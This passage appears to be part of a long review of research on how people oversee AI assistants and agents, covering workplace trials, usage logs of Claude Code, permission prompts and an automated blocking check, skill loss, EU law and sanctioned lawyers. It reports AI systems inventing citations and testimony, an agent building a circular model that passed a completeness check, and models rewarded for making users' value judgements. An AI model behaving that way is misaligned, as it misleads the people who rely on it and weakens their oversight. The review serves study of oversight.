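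In the other study, Dell'Acqua, who also ran the recruiter experiment, and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports that on tasks within GPT-4's ability, such as developing ideas for a new shoe, consultants with AI completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced better work.

The researchers also designed a task that GPT-4 would tend to get wrong. Consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from staff interviews. The spreadsheet seemed to point to one answer, but details in the interviews changed how to interpret the figures. Consultants without AI were right about 84% of the time, compared with 70% for those with AI and 60% for those who had also received an introduction to using it.

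Most consultants therefore still reached the right answer, but AI led perhaps one in five to a wrong answer they would otherwise have avoided. Graders also gave higher marks to the written recommendations of consultants with AI, including those who chose the wrong brand. A manager who judged the recommendations by how well they were written would have thought that AI had helped.

The introduction may have done harm by making people more willing to use the AI, though the experiment can't confirm this. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one might well solve the brand problem. But a reviewer still faces the same difficulty as the consultants, who couldn't tell from GPT-4's answers that they had moved from tasks it did well to one it did badly.

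### When the AI reviews the person

In one large deployment, Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, reversed the usual roles by having AI check clinicians' work. It built a tool called AI Consult on an OpenAI model, which checks the electronic record in the background while the clinician sees the patient. The tool shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a possible concern and red for a serious one. The clinician must look at a red alert before continuing but still decides what to do.

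Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. OpenAI carried out the study with Penda, and both had an interest in a good result.

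This is one of the few workplace results that measure the quality of decisions rather than their number. It came only after Penda had coached its staff to pay attention to the alerts. The reviewers judged written records, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. The study found no significant difference in how many patients later reported not feeling better.

The design avoids several problems that weaken human review. The clinician forms an independent view before seeing any advice, and spends no extra effort on cases where the tool finds nothing wrong. The software does the tedious work of checking every record equally closely. A clinician who misses an alert does no worse than without the tool. The remaining danger is that a false alarm persuades a clinician to change a correct treatment.

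The pump analyst could likewise write the recommendation first and then ask the assistant to find claims that the tender documents contradict. That would give up most of the time saved on drafting, which may be why companies more often have the assistant write the draft and a person check it.

### How hard the work feels

Output figures don't measure how hard the work is for the person doing it. Researchers most often measure this with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire developed at NASA in the 1980s. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their own effort, frustration and performance. Researchers report the six ratings separately or combine them into one score.

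NASA-TLX measures how demanding a task felt, which doesn't reliably indicate how well the person did it. A low score may mean that the assistant made checking easier, or that the person didn't check. Ma, Iqbal and colleagues used four of the NASA-TLX scales when they observed 20 professionals working with an agent. Participants who were more comfortable trusting AI were much more confident in the result (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no better than anyone else's. They also tended to report a lower workload, although that relationship was not statistically significant.

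In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee and colleagues, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 people who used AI in office work and collected 936 examples of how they used it. People reported spending less effort on finding information and writing, and more on oversight, which included directing the AI, verifying its output and fitting that output into their own work.

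Survey respondents with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) also cites the first result. The survey can't establish which causes which, and people may trust the AI most on easy tasks that need little thought. It also relies on people noticing their own lack of thought, so it would miss an analyst who never wondered whether a cost figure was right.

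Research from 2026 suggests that the new work can be tiring. For *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, Ranganathan and Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months studying a US technology company with about 200 employees. Staff worked faster, took on tasks others used to do, and let work spread into breaks and evenings, often without being asked. The study followed one company and had no comparison group, so it can't measure how much AI contributed to these changes.

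Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, mostly from Boston Consulting Group, surveyed 1,488 US workers for *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*. Workers whose AI use involved a lot of oversight reported about 12% more mental fatigue than those whose use involved little. Jobs that require close supervision of AI may be more tiring for other reasons too. Fatigue from checking still matters for how many errors reviewers catch, because they probably give their tenth report of the day less attention than their first.

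*Botsitting*, by rawveg, describes a survey by Glean, which sells AI software to companies. The 6,000 office workers surveyed in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia said AI saved them 11 hours a week. They also said they spent 6.4 hours a week giving AI systems context, supervising them and fixing their mistakes.

Subtracting the 6.4 hours from the 11 hours saved leaves 4.6, and the post treats the 6.4 hours as cancelling most of the saving. But if people had already deducted that time when they estimated the 11 hours, the subtraction counts it twice. Both figures are also guesses about a normal week, and few people could say how long the same work would have taken them without AI.

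Some of the checking falls on colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites records on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams from Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering work. Individual developers produced more with AI, but the time spent reviewing their code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code change all grew several times faster than their output. Because these are records rather than results from a trial, other changes in the teams may have contributed. But surveys of how much time developers save with AI would miss the extra time their reviewers spend.

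### Finishing more and understanding less

Ma, Iqbal and colleagues observed this trade-off between speed and understanding among 20 data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers at a large technology company. Each participant had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a firm, using GitHub Copilot with a Claude model, and said their thoughts aloud as they worked.

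The data did not record who had left, as the instructions pointed out, so participants had to invent a stand-in for that information. Without human direction, the agent usually built the stand-in from the same facts that it then used for the predictions. The model appeared more than 90% accurate only because it was recovering the rule that the agent had used to create the stand-in.

Participants who stayed more involved finished less of the task (correlation −0.59) but understood more of what they had made (0.73). Two designers submitted complete work but scored zero on the questions about it. One of them had sent the agent only two messages, the second asking whether the result met all the requirements. This was a check that every part was present, and the agent's model passed it despite being circular.

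The evidence for the loss of understanding is stronger than the evidence for the suggestion in the paper's abstract that delegating more led to more invalid solutions. Participants who left building the model to the agent earned 52% of the available marks for validity, compared with 62% for those who steered it themselves. With so few people, this gap could easily be chance, and the researchers describe their results as hypotheses to test.

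More worryingly, few participants noticed the trap. Of the 15 who built a model, 11 built one with the circular flaw, and none of the 11 noticed it. Four of the 11 were experts by the study's measure. Experts explained their models better on average, but three of the eight experts understood nothing about what they had submitted. One of those three had handed the work to three subagents and ran out of time before reading the result.

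Participants also reviewed a flawed analysis without AI. More than half noticed most of the errors that were visible in the text. But nobody noticed that the text discussed what a negative relationship would mean, even though the figure beside it, −0.005, showed practically no relationship. To catch that error, they had to compare a sentence with a number, as the pump analyst has to compare a cost claim with a tender document.

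The 30-minute limit made finishing conflict with understanding more than it often would at work. The company had given real job applicants several days for the same task. With more time, some participants would surely have gone back to check, but others would not have, because people have less reason to keep working on a finished document than on a half-finished one.

Seven of the study's 12 novices said beforehand that they usually stayed more involved than they turned out to be, and none said they were usually less involved. This suggests that what people say about their checking is weak evidence of how much they do. The same caution applies to Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, in which several of 17 scientists described checking AI answers against the original publications, though they may well do so.

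### Why trials and self-reports disagree

Self-reported gains are usually much larger than measured ones. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked instead about the value of their work, the median estimate fell to between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

Both answers can be honest, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. A researcher who builds an interactive chart in ten minutes instead of a day is many times faster at making charts, but might not have made that chart at all if it had taken a day. In a survey of 132 of its own engineers and researchers, Anthropic (2025) found that 27% of the work they did with its assistant, Claude, would not have happened without it. Respondents reported an average productivity gain of 50%.

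Some of the difference is error. The developers in the 2025 trial were wrong by 39 percentage points about work they had just done. Using AI may feel faster because it takes less effort, and time spent waiting for an answer is easy to forget. METR examined seven survey respondents who had reported at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the mistake in the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

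Surveys tend to overstate the benefits of AI tools because they attract enthusiasts. Trials understate them when enthusiasts refuse to take part or withhold the tasks where they expect AI to help most, as happened in METR's second trial. The true average benefit of current tools probably lies between the two estimates and varies a great deal with the task.

How much time AI saves depends largely on how easy the result is to check. It saves the most time when checking is quick, or when people decide not to check. Anthropic's staff said they liked to delegate work they could verify quickly, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. Some spent more time on tasks with Claude than without it, mainly because they had to clean up its code or work out what it did.

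An analyst who finishes a report in 30 minutes instead of three hours may have had an excellent draft that was easy to confirm, or may have signed it without reading it. To tell which, a researcher has to measure the remaining errors as well as the time. In the farming study, analysts with the agent were faster and made fewer serious errors than the few who worked without it, so speed doesn't prove carelessness.

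### Counting the time spent checking

Suppose the pump analyst takes three hours to write a recommendation without AI, and 5% of these recommendations contain a serious error. With the assistant, a draft takes 15 minutes, but 20% of drafts contain a serious error. Checking a draft against the tender documents takes an hour and finds half of those errors. Each error found takes another hour to fix. An error that gets through takes up 20 hours of other people's time, because the purchasing department has to reopen the contract and engineers have to retest the pumps. For simplicity, assume the analyst never introduces an error into a correct draft.

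| Average minutes per report | Drafting | Checking and repair | Later work by others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 180 | 0 | 60 | 240 |
| Assistant, draft checked | 15 | 66 | 120 | 201 |
| Assistant, draft not checked | 15 | 0 | 240 | 255 |

The analyst's own timesheet shows the assistant saving 99 minutes if the analyst checks the draft and 165 if not. Across the whole hospital, the assistant saves 39 minutes with the check, but without it the work takes 15 minutes longer than it would with no assistant.

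By skipping an hour of reviewing and an average of six minutes of repairs, the analyst appears to save an extra 66 minutes, but the hospital loses 120 minutes of other people's work as a result. A survey that asks the analyst about time saved would record the 165 minutes, as would software that measures how long the document was open. Becker and colleagues' trial did better because it included the time developers spent on checking and on changes that reviewers asked for, but it left out the reviewers' own time and any faults that came to light later.

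The result depends on the assistant's error rate. If only 5% of drafts contained a serious error, an unchecked report would take 75 minutes in total and a checked one about 107, so the hour of checking would waste time. The two totals are equal at an error rate of about 10.5%. Timesheets and satisfaction surveys don't measure this rate, so a company would need to estimate it for that kind of report to tell whether its staff are saving time or skipping necessary work.

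The table also counts only hours. If a missed error could result in an unsafe pump, the hour of checking may be worth it even at a far lower error rate.

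## Usage records and studies over time

Companies that run AI assistants keep records of millions of conversations. These records cover ordinary work, with no planted errors, and researchers can use them to compare new users with experienced ones. The records cannot show whether people lose the ability to check the AI's work, because measuring that requires testing people without the AI.

### What a conversation log can show

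A log records who gave the instructions, which actions the user approved and how often the user stepped in, but not what the user did between messages. Suppose the pump analyst receives a recommendation, writes nothing for 40 minutes and then asks for a shorter version. The log would look the same whether the analyst spent that time comparing every figure with the tender documents or taking a break.

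Anthropic met this limit when it built an "AI fluency index" from 9,830 conversations with Claude. Of the 24 behaviours it counts as signs of safe and effective use, 13 happen outside the chat, such as considering the consequences of sharing what the AI wrote, so the conversations don't show them. The Decoder reports that people were less likely to check for errors when the output looked polished. Polished output may make people less careful, but people with a finished document may also leave the chat and check it elsewhere.

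Approval rates are just as ambiguous. Suppose an agent asks permission for 1,000 actions, five of them dangerous. A careful user refuses those five and 25 harmless ones they would rather do differently, while a careless user refuses 30 at random. Both approve 97% of requests, but the careless user will probably approve all five dangerous ones.

In most of these studies, a Claude model rather than a person reads each conversation and answers a fixed set of questions about it, such as who directed the work. Researchers receive only totals and summaries, which protects users' privacy but makes misclassified conversations hard to find. Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) warns that Claude will give an answer even when nothing in the conversation supports one.

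### Automatic approval and interruption

When Anthropic first studied how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code, the agent asked permission before each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions turned off all manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

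Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to stop the agent midway. Experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, a person can oversee an agent well without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

A less flattering interpretation is approval fatigue, in which users turn off the prompts because they are tired of answering them. Interruptions could still rise, because without prompts users can no longer refuse an action and have to interrupt instead. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons, they correct or inform the agent midway in only about 3% of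 turns.

The most experienced users may also differ from the rest in other ways. The data covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published its results the following February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. The experienced users who approve everything automatically may also not be the ones who interrupt. If they were monitoring selectively, they would interrupt often in automatically approved sessions, mostly when the agent did something risky. The published figures combine all sessions, so they don't show whether this happens.

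Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provided stronger evidence of complacency. It announced that an automated check would replace most permission prompts, and reported that users approved 97% of them. It also described an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in a coding environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

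The automated check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. Testers stopped only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 89.6%.

Anthropic was promoting the feature, and the announcement doesn't include how often the check blocks safe commands. The testers had no files of their own to protect, so developers at work are probably more careful. Low stakes alone would not explain why testers did worse later in a session, since the stakes never changed. However, those who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier to begin with.

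Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, but only 3% of its permission requests. Some users surely rejected plans because they had changed their minds, but plans are also easier to judge than commands. A plan describes what the agent will do for the user, whereas a command is one of dozens or hundreds and is usually harmless. The most plausible explanation is that people choose what to read by how easy it is to judge rather than by how dangerous it is, and so skip dangerous commands along with harmless ones.

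People also seem less involved in complicated work. Anthropic examined individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and found that some form of human involvement was visible for 87% of actions in the simplest tasks and 67% in the most complex. Claude Code partly made up for this by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but that helps only if it can detect its own uncertainty.

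### Who decides what the agent does

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged whether the user or Claude had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

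The 70% may overstate how much people decide for themselves. In the farming study, many analysts chose a measure of productivity after the agent had argued for it. If an analyst then told the agent to use that measure, a classifier could easily label the decision as the analyst's.

The study also found that people who knew their subject got better results. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task, so an accountant who knew exactly what a script had to check could count as an expert without being able to program. Novices reached "verified success", which requires evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, experts reached verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Experts also delegated more. Each of their prompts set off about 12 actions, compared with five for novices.

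Part of this link comes from how expertise and success were measured. The classifier rated expertise partly by what users asked Claude to verify, and success partly by whether tests passed, so a user who asked for tests could score higher on both. Passing tests is also incomplete evidence of good work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that agents can produce correct outputs for the wrong reasons, so users need to review how an agent worked as well as what it produced.

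### How far people rework an answer

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 249,834 ordinary chats with Claude from 25 April to 9 May 2026. The researchers, all at Stanford University, chose the questions, and Anthropic ran the analysis and gave them the totals. Anthropic (2026), which announced early results in August, says that it could review the work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but that it had no other say in the findings. The sample included only chats from Free, Pro and Max plans, not from companies' Team and Enterprise accounts.

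The person led and the AI assisted in 72% of conversations. The AI did most or all of the work in 18% of conversations overall, but the share was 59% for making slides and 5% for personal medical guidance.

People reworked the AI's answers more often as the stakes rose, except at the highest level. Reworking was the main response in 46% of trivial tasks and 60% of "consequential" ones, which affect outsiders or are hard to undo. It fell to 52% at the highest stakes, such as regulatory filings and contracts. The share of people who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% on consequential tasks to 21% at the highest stakes. Unmodified use fell from 21% on trivial tasks to 13% at the highest stakes.

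Shao and colleagues interpret the change at the highest stakes in two ways. In their results, they describe people scrutinising the output most closely before relying on it, but in their conclusion they warn that oversight may weaken "precisely where it matters most". Both could be true. Someone who doesn't know contract law has to ask the assistant what a clause means before they can object to it, but an explanation from the same assistant is not an independent check.

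Users can rework an answer without checking it. For example, an analyst might ask the assistant to fit its recommendation to a hospital's template without checking any of the figures.

The study also found "friction", meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in about half of conversations. Hallucination, where the AI makes something up, caused the friction in 8.3% of those, or about 4% of all conversations. When users corrected a factual error, the friction led to something useful 77% of the time. But an invented maintenance cost that nobody questions may cause no friction, and researchers can't calculate the share of errors that users catch without knowing how many errors went unquestioned.

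These figures depend on how well Claude classified the conversations. The researchers tested each question on ten public conversations. Claude's answers initially matched theirs 56% of the time, and they reworded the questions until the match was 100%. That match is weak evidence of accuracy because they tuned the questions on the same conversations. Even on ten new conversations, a classifier with a true accuracy of 75% would get a perfect score about 6% of the time.

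About 37% of all Claude conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks, rather than the "over half" stated in Anthropic's announcement. The paper's figure of 56% excludes the 34% of conversations that had no task with clear stakes.

### Handing over value judgements

People sometimes ask an assistant to decide what is right or what matters. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, hand over value judgements, or hand over personal decisions and actions.

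Severe cases of each occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle included a moderate or severe case of at least one, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Users who handed over value judgements typically asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative. They almost always asked for the verdict outright and rarely disputed it.

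The severity ratings are approximate. Over 95% of them fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a model that rated every conversation "mild" would also be within one level in all but the severe cases.

Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs of any of the three risks received a thumbs-up more often than average. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, users who appeared to have acted on the output tended to rate such conversations poorly. A thumbs-up may therefore reflect relief at having an answer more than the quality of the answer.

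Asking for a moral opinion does not by itself show poor oversight, and most of these conversations concerned private life. The researchers found no clear case of a user adopting a value judgement that was not their own, although people who later regret a judgement seldom return to the chat to say so. But the pump analyst also makes value judgements, such as how to weigh ease of use against price, and could be just as content to leave those to the assistant.

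### Losing a skill and never learning it

Some of Anthropic's engineers worry that relying on Claude will make them less able to supervise it. People who rely on an assistant could lose the skills needed to check its work, or never develop them. For example, an experienced pump analyst who stops reading tender documents may get worse at it, but could probably recover the skill with practice. A new analyst who has always had the assistant may never learn it.

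The best-known evidence that professionals lose an existing skill comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and after its introduction. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

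The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall in detection. If AI did cause it, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. An experienced doctor is unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in three months, but could get used to software that points them out. Retraining would help with lost skill, while regular examinations without the software might be enough to restore attention. In either case, a doctor who finds fewer growths unaided is probably less likely to notice one that the software misses.

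To test whether people learn less with AI, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn a new programming library with or without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it (p = 0.010) and were not significantly faster at the original task. The gap was about 0.75 standard deviations, but with so few people, the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. The lowest scores came from people who had delegated the work to the AI, but the developers chose how much to delegate, so this doesn't show that delegation caused the low scores.

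These developers were new to the library, so they had not lost a skill, but they would still struggle to review an agent's code that used it.

Bastani and colleagues (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2025) found a similar effect in an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students learning mathematics. An ordinary chatbot raised students' practice scores by 48%, but once they lost access to it, they scored 17% worse than students who had never had it. A second version, designed to give hints instead of answers, raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the later harm. The students with the ordinary chatbot seem to have used it instead of learning the material. The experiment provides little evidence about people who already know the mathematics.

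AI may even help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with software that marks growths performed better in their later colonoscopies than doctors trained without it. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. But this kind of tool could plausibly teach, because trainees still do the examination themselves and see many marked examples. Learners don't get that practice when an assistant writes the code or solves the equation for them.

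### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that approval fatigue leads users to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests, and that users then become less able to judge the work. Developers may train new models on feedback from these users, which would make the problem worse.

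The first step is well supported, because the paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. But this decline occurred within a single session and might disappear after a night's sleep. People who stop reading prompts may also still be able to understand them.

Evidence that the ability itself fades is weaker. The Polish doctors used software that marks images, without dialogue or approvals. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early research in which people who wrote essays with a language model had less brain connectivity, but this does not show how well they could check an essay.

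The experiments by Shen and Tamkin and by Bastani and colleagues more strongly support the claim that people who use AI while learning may never acquire the skills to check it. However, participants in both used AI to do or learn a task, not to oversee an agent. The hint-giving tutor shows that the damage is avoidable. This fits the paper's view that the problem is how companies design and deploy AI, and it counts against the stronger claim that using AI inevitably makes people worse at checking it.

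The study of value judgements gives some support to the claim about training. If users rate an assistant highly for making their judgements for them, training on those immediate ratings may encourage it to keep doing so. Sharma and colleagues found that even a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes favoured this kind of response. This effect is more limited than the one Mitchell and colleagues describe, because it concerns ratings of chats rather than careless approvals of an agent's actions.

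Experienced Claude Code users are a partial counterexample, since they interrupted more often than beginners. They may have learned how the agent tends to fail, which people can learn only by using it. But interruption rates do not measure what share of the agent's errors users caught.

None of these studies measured the same people's catch rates before and after long use of an assistant. A hospital group could do so by introducing its assistant at randomly chosen sites first. Analysts at every site would check, without AI, reports with planted errors before the rollout and again a year later. Comparing experienced analysts with new ones would show whether any harm came from lost skill or from a failure to learn. Repeating the test after a month without the assistant would show how quickly people recover.

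Mitchell and colleagues recommend pauses at important moments, displays that help users catch up on what an agent is doing, and workplace rules that give people rest and practice. Anthropic's auto mode instead deals with fatigue by removing most approvals. It goes back to asking the user after its automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Given how few dangerous commands the testers caught, this approach is probably safer overall than asking about everything. But the user then has to judge the agent's most suspicious requests after a long stretch without reviewing any.

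## Law, courts and professional cases: who answers for the result

If a user approves a dangerous command that an agent proposed, most people would call the user responsible. They could mean that the user caused the damage, because refusing would have prevented it. They could mean that the user understood the command well enough to defend approving it. Or they could mean only that the user should take the blame, for example by losing a job or paying compensation.

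People often have some of these three kinds of responsibility without the others. In the farming study, analysts gave good reasons for choices that a coin flip had mostly determined, usually without mentioning the agent that had supplied the reasons. A pump analyst who signs whatever the assistant recommends has little influence on the purchase and couldn't defend it in detail, but the board will still blame the analyst if the pumps fail.

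Under EU data protection law, it can matter whether a person really influenced a decision. The EU AI Act mainly concerns whether that person could understand and overrule the system. Malpractice suits and court sanctions determine who pays.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the Act covers "high-risk" AI systems. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

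- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

Another article requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

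Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, but awareness of the bias may not protect people from it. In Qazi's first trial, planted errors lowered scores even among physicians trained to evaluate AI answers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that the Act uses the term only for over-trust. Article 14 doesn't mention the opposite mistake of rejecting good output, which did more damage than missed errors in several experiments.

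A hospital could comply with Article 14 even if its reviewers approved everything, because the article gives them the power to override the system but doesn't set a share of errors they must catch. Johann Laux, who studies oversight law at the Oxford Internet Institute, said on its podcast that a company might satisfy such a rule by handing an employee two sheets of paper saying that bias and errors are bad, then ticking the box for instruction on a checklist. To learn whether the instructions work, the company would have to test the employee afterwards, which Laux concedes is slow and expensive.

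Technical standards should eventually specify what effective oversight involves, but they are late, which is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties. According to CMS, a law firm, the duties will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products already covered by safety rules, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

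### Whether an assistant at work is covered

For stand-alone systems, the high-risk classification depends on what the system is meant to do, so a general-purpose assistant doesn't become high-risk just because people use it at work. High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Choosing a supplier of infusion pumps is not on that list, so the pump analyst's assistant probably falls outside Article 14, even though a bad choice could injure patients.

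The answer changes if the hospital sets up the same assistant to rank job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the system would be high-risk even if a person made the final decision, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. The hospital could also take on the duties of a provider, which Secure Privacy says happens when an organisation repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use. It is less clear what happens when one recruiter pastes a few CVs into a chat without the employer's knowledge.

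The Act exempts some systems that play a minor part, such as those that improve work a person has already finished. An assistant that checks a completed report might therefore qualify where one that writes the first draft would not. But the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, as those that rank job applicants normally do.

### When a person's part is too small to count

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, but someone who has consented can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

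Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, a company can't avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by paying an employee to click "approve" on every one. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

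Without the ruling, the lender would have been considered the decision-maker, even though it could not explain the score. SCHUFA could explain the score but would have had no duty to, because it would not have been considered to have made a decision.

The court gave no figure for how much reliance counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. An agreement rate can't settle the question, because careful and careless loan officers can agree with the score equally often. A better test would use the farming study's method, attaching different scores to copies of the same test file to see how often the officer's decision changes. Article 22 protects individuals from decisions about them, so it would not apply to the farming analysts or the pump analyst, whose decisions concern a service and a purchase.

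### Invented citations and a refunded report

Courts have produced the largest public record of professionals who failed to check an assistant's work. Most cases involve citations of judgments that don't exist. New Mexico's supreme court fined the lawyer Stephen Aarons $5,000 because his appeal brief in a murder case relied on testimony ChatGPT had invented. According to *Un avocat a été sanctionné pour avoir présenté un faux témoignage*, Aarons had given ChatGPT a transcript and other case documents.

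Some penalties affect a lawyer's work more directly. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a US federal judge barred a California lawyer from an insurance case over fictitious citations in three filings, and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. The European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer over a submission full of inaccuracies and citation mistakes (So, 2026, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*).

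Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known database of such cases. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. It mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, as Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases*.

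Most of these cases involve people representing themselves, not professionals. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October, when it had 1,492 US entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them and lawyers for 587. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction, and 158 recorded a payment, with a median of $3,000. A barrister's list of 100 confirmed, suspected and disputed UK incidents has a similar mix, with 64% attributed to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers or law firms (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

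The size of a penalty does not reliably show how badly the review failed. In several US cases that Vaquill describes, the judges said they would probably have been more lenient if the lawyers had promptly admitted the problem.

Charlotin's count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Some of the fall may disappear as recent decisions are added to the database. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools. If that is right, lawyers are receiving fewer invented citations but may be no better at catching them.

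Deloitte's Australian firm had a similar failure in 2025. The government had agreed to pay it about A$440,000 for a report on a computer system that penalises welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited publications that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o and refunded the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

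Unlike most of the failures in the experiments, these involved errors that were easy to find. Anyone with a legal database can check in a minute or two whether a judgment exists, so the professionals probably could have caught the errors, but they didn't look. In terms of the earlier formula, c was tiny and L was large, so a lawyer who understood the risk should have checked. Some, like Aarons, said they hadn't known that AI could make things up.

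The errors were found because someone outside the drafting process checked the work. Opposing lawyers have a strong motive to look up a citation, and Rudge knew the subject well. A hospital board seldom has a reader like that for its pump report. A wrong maintenance cost is also harder to spot than a judgment that doesn't exist.

These cases don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many documents lawyers file with AI's help or what share of invented citations courts notice. Vaquill counted 361 US entries involving lawyers for 2026 up to mid-October. About one filing in 28,000 would have contained an invented citation if US lawyers had filed ten million documents with AI's help and courts had noticed every such citation, but about one in 280 if lawyers had filed one million and courts had noticed only a tenth of the problems.

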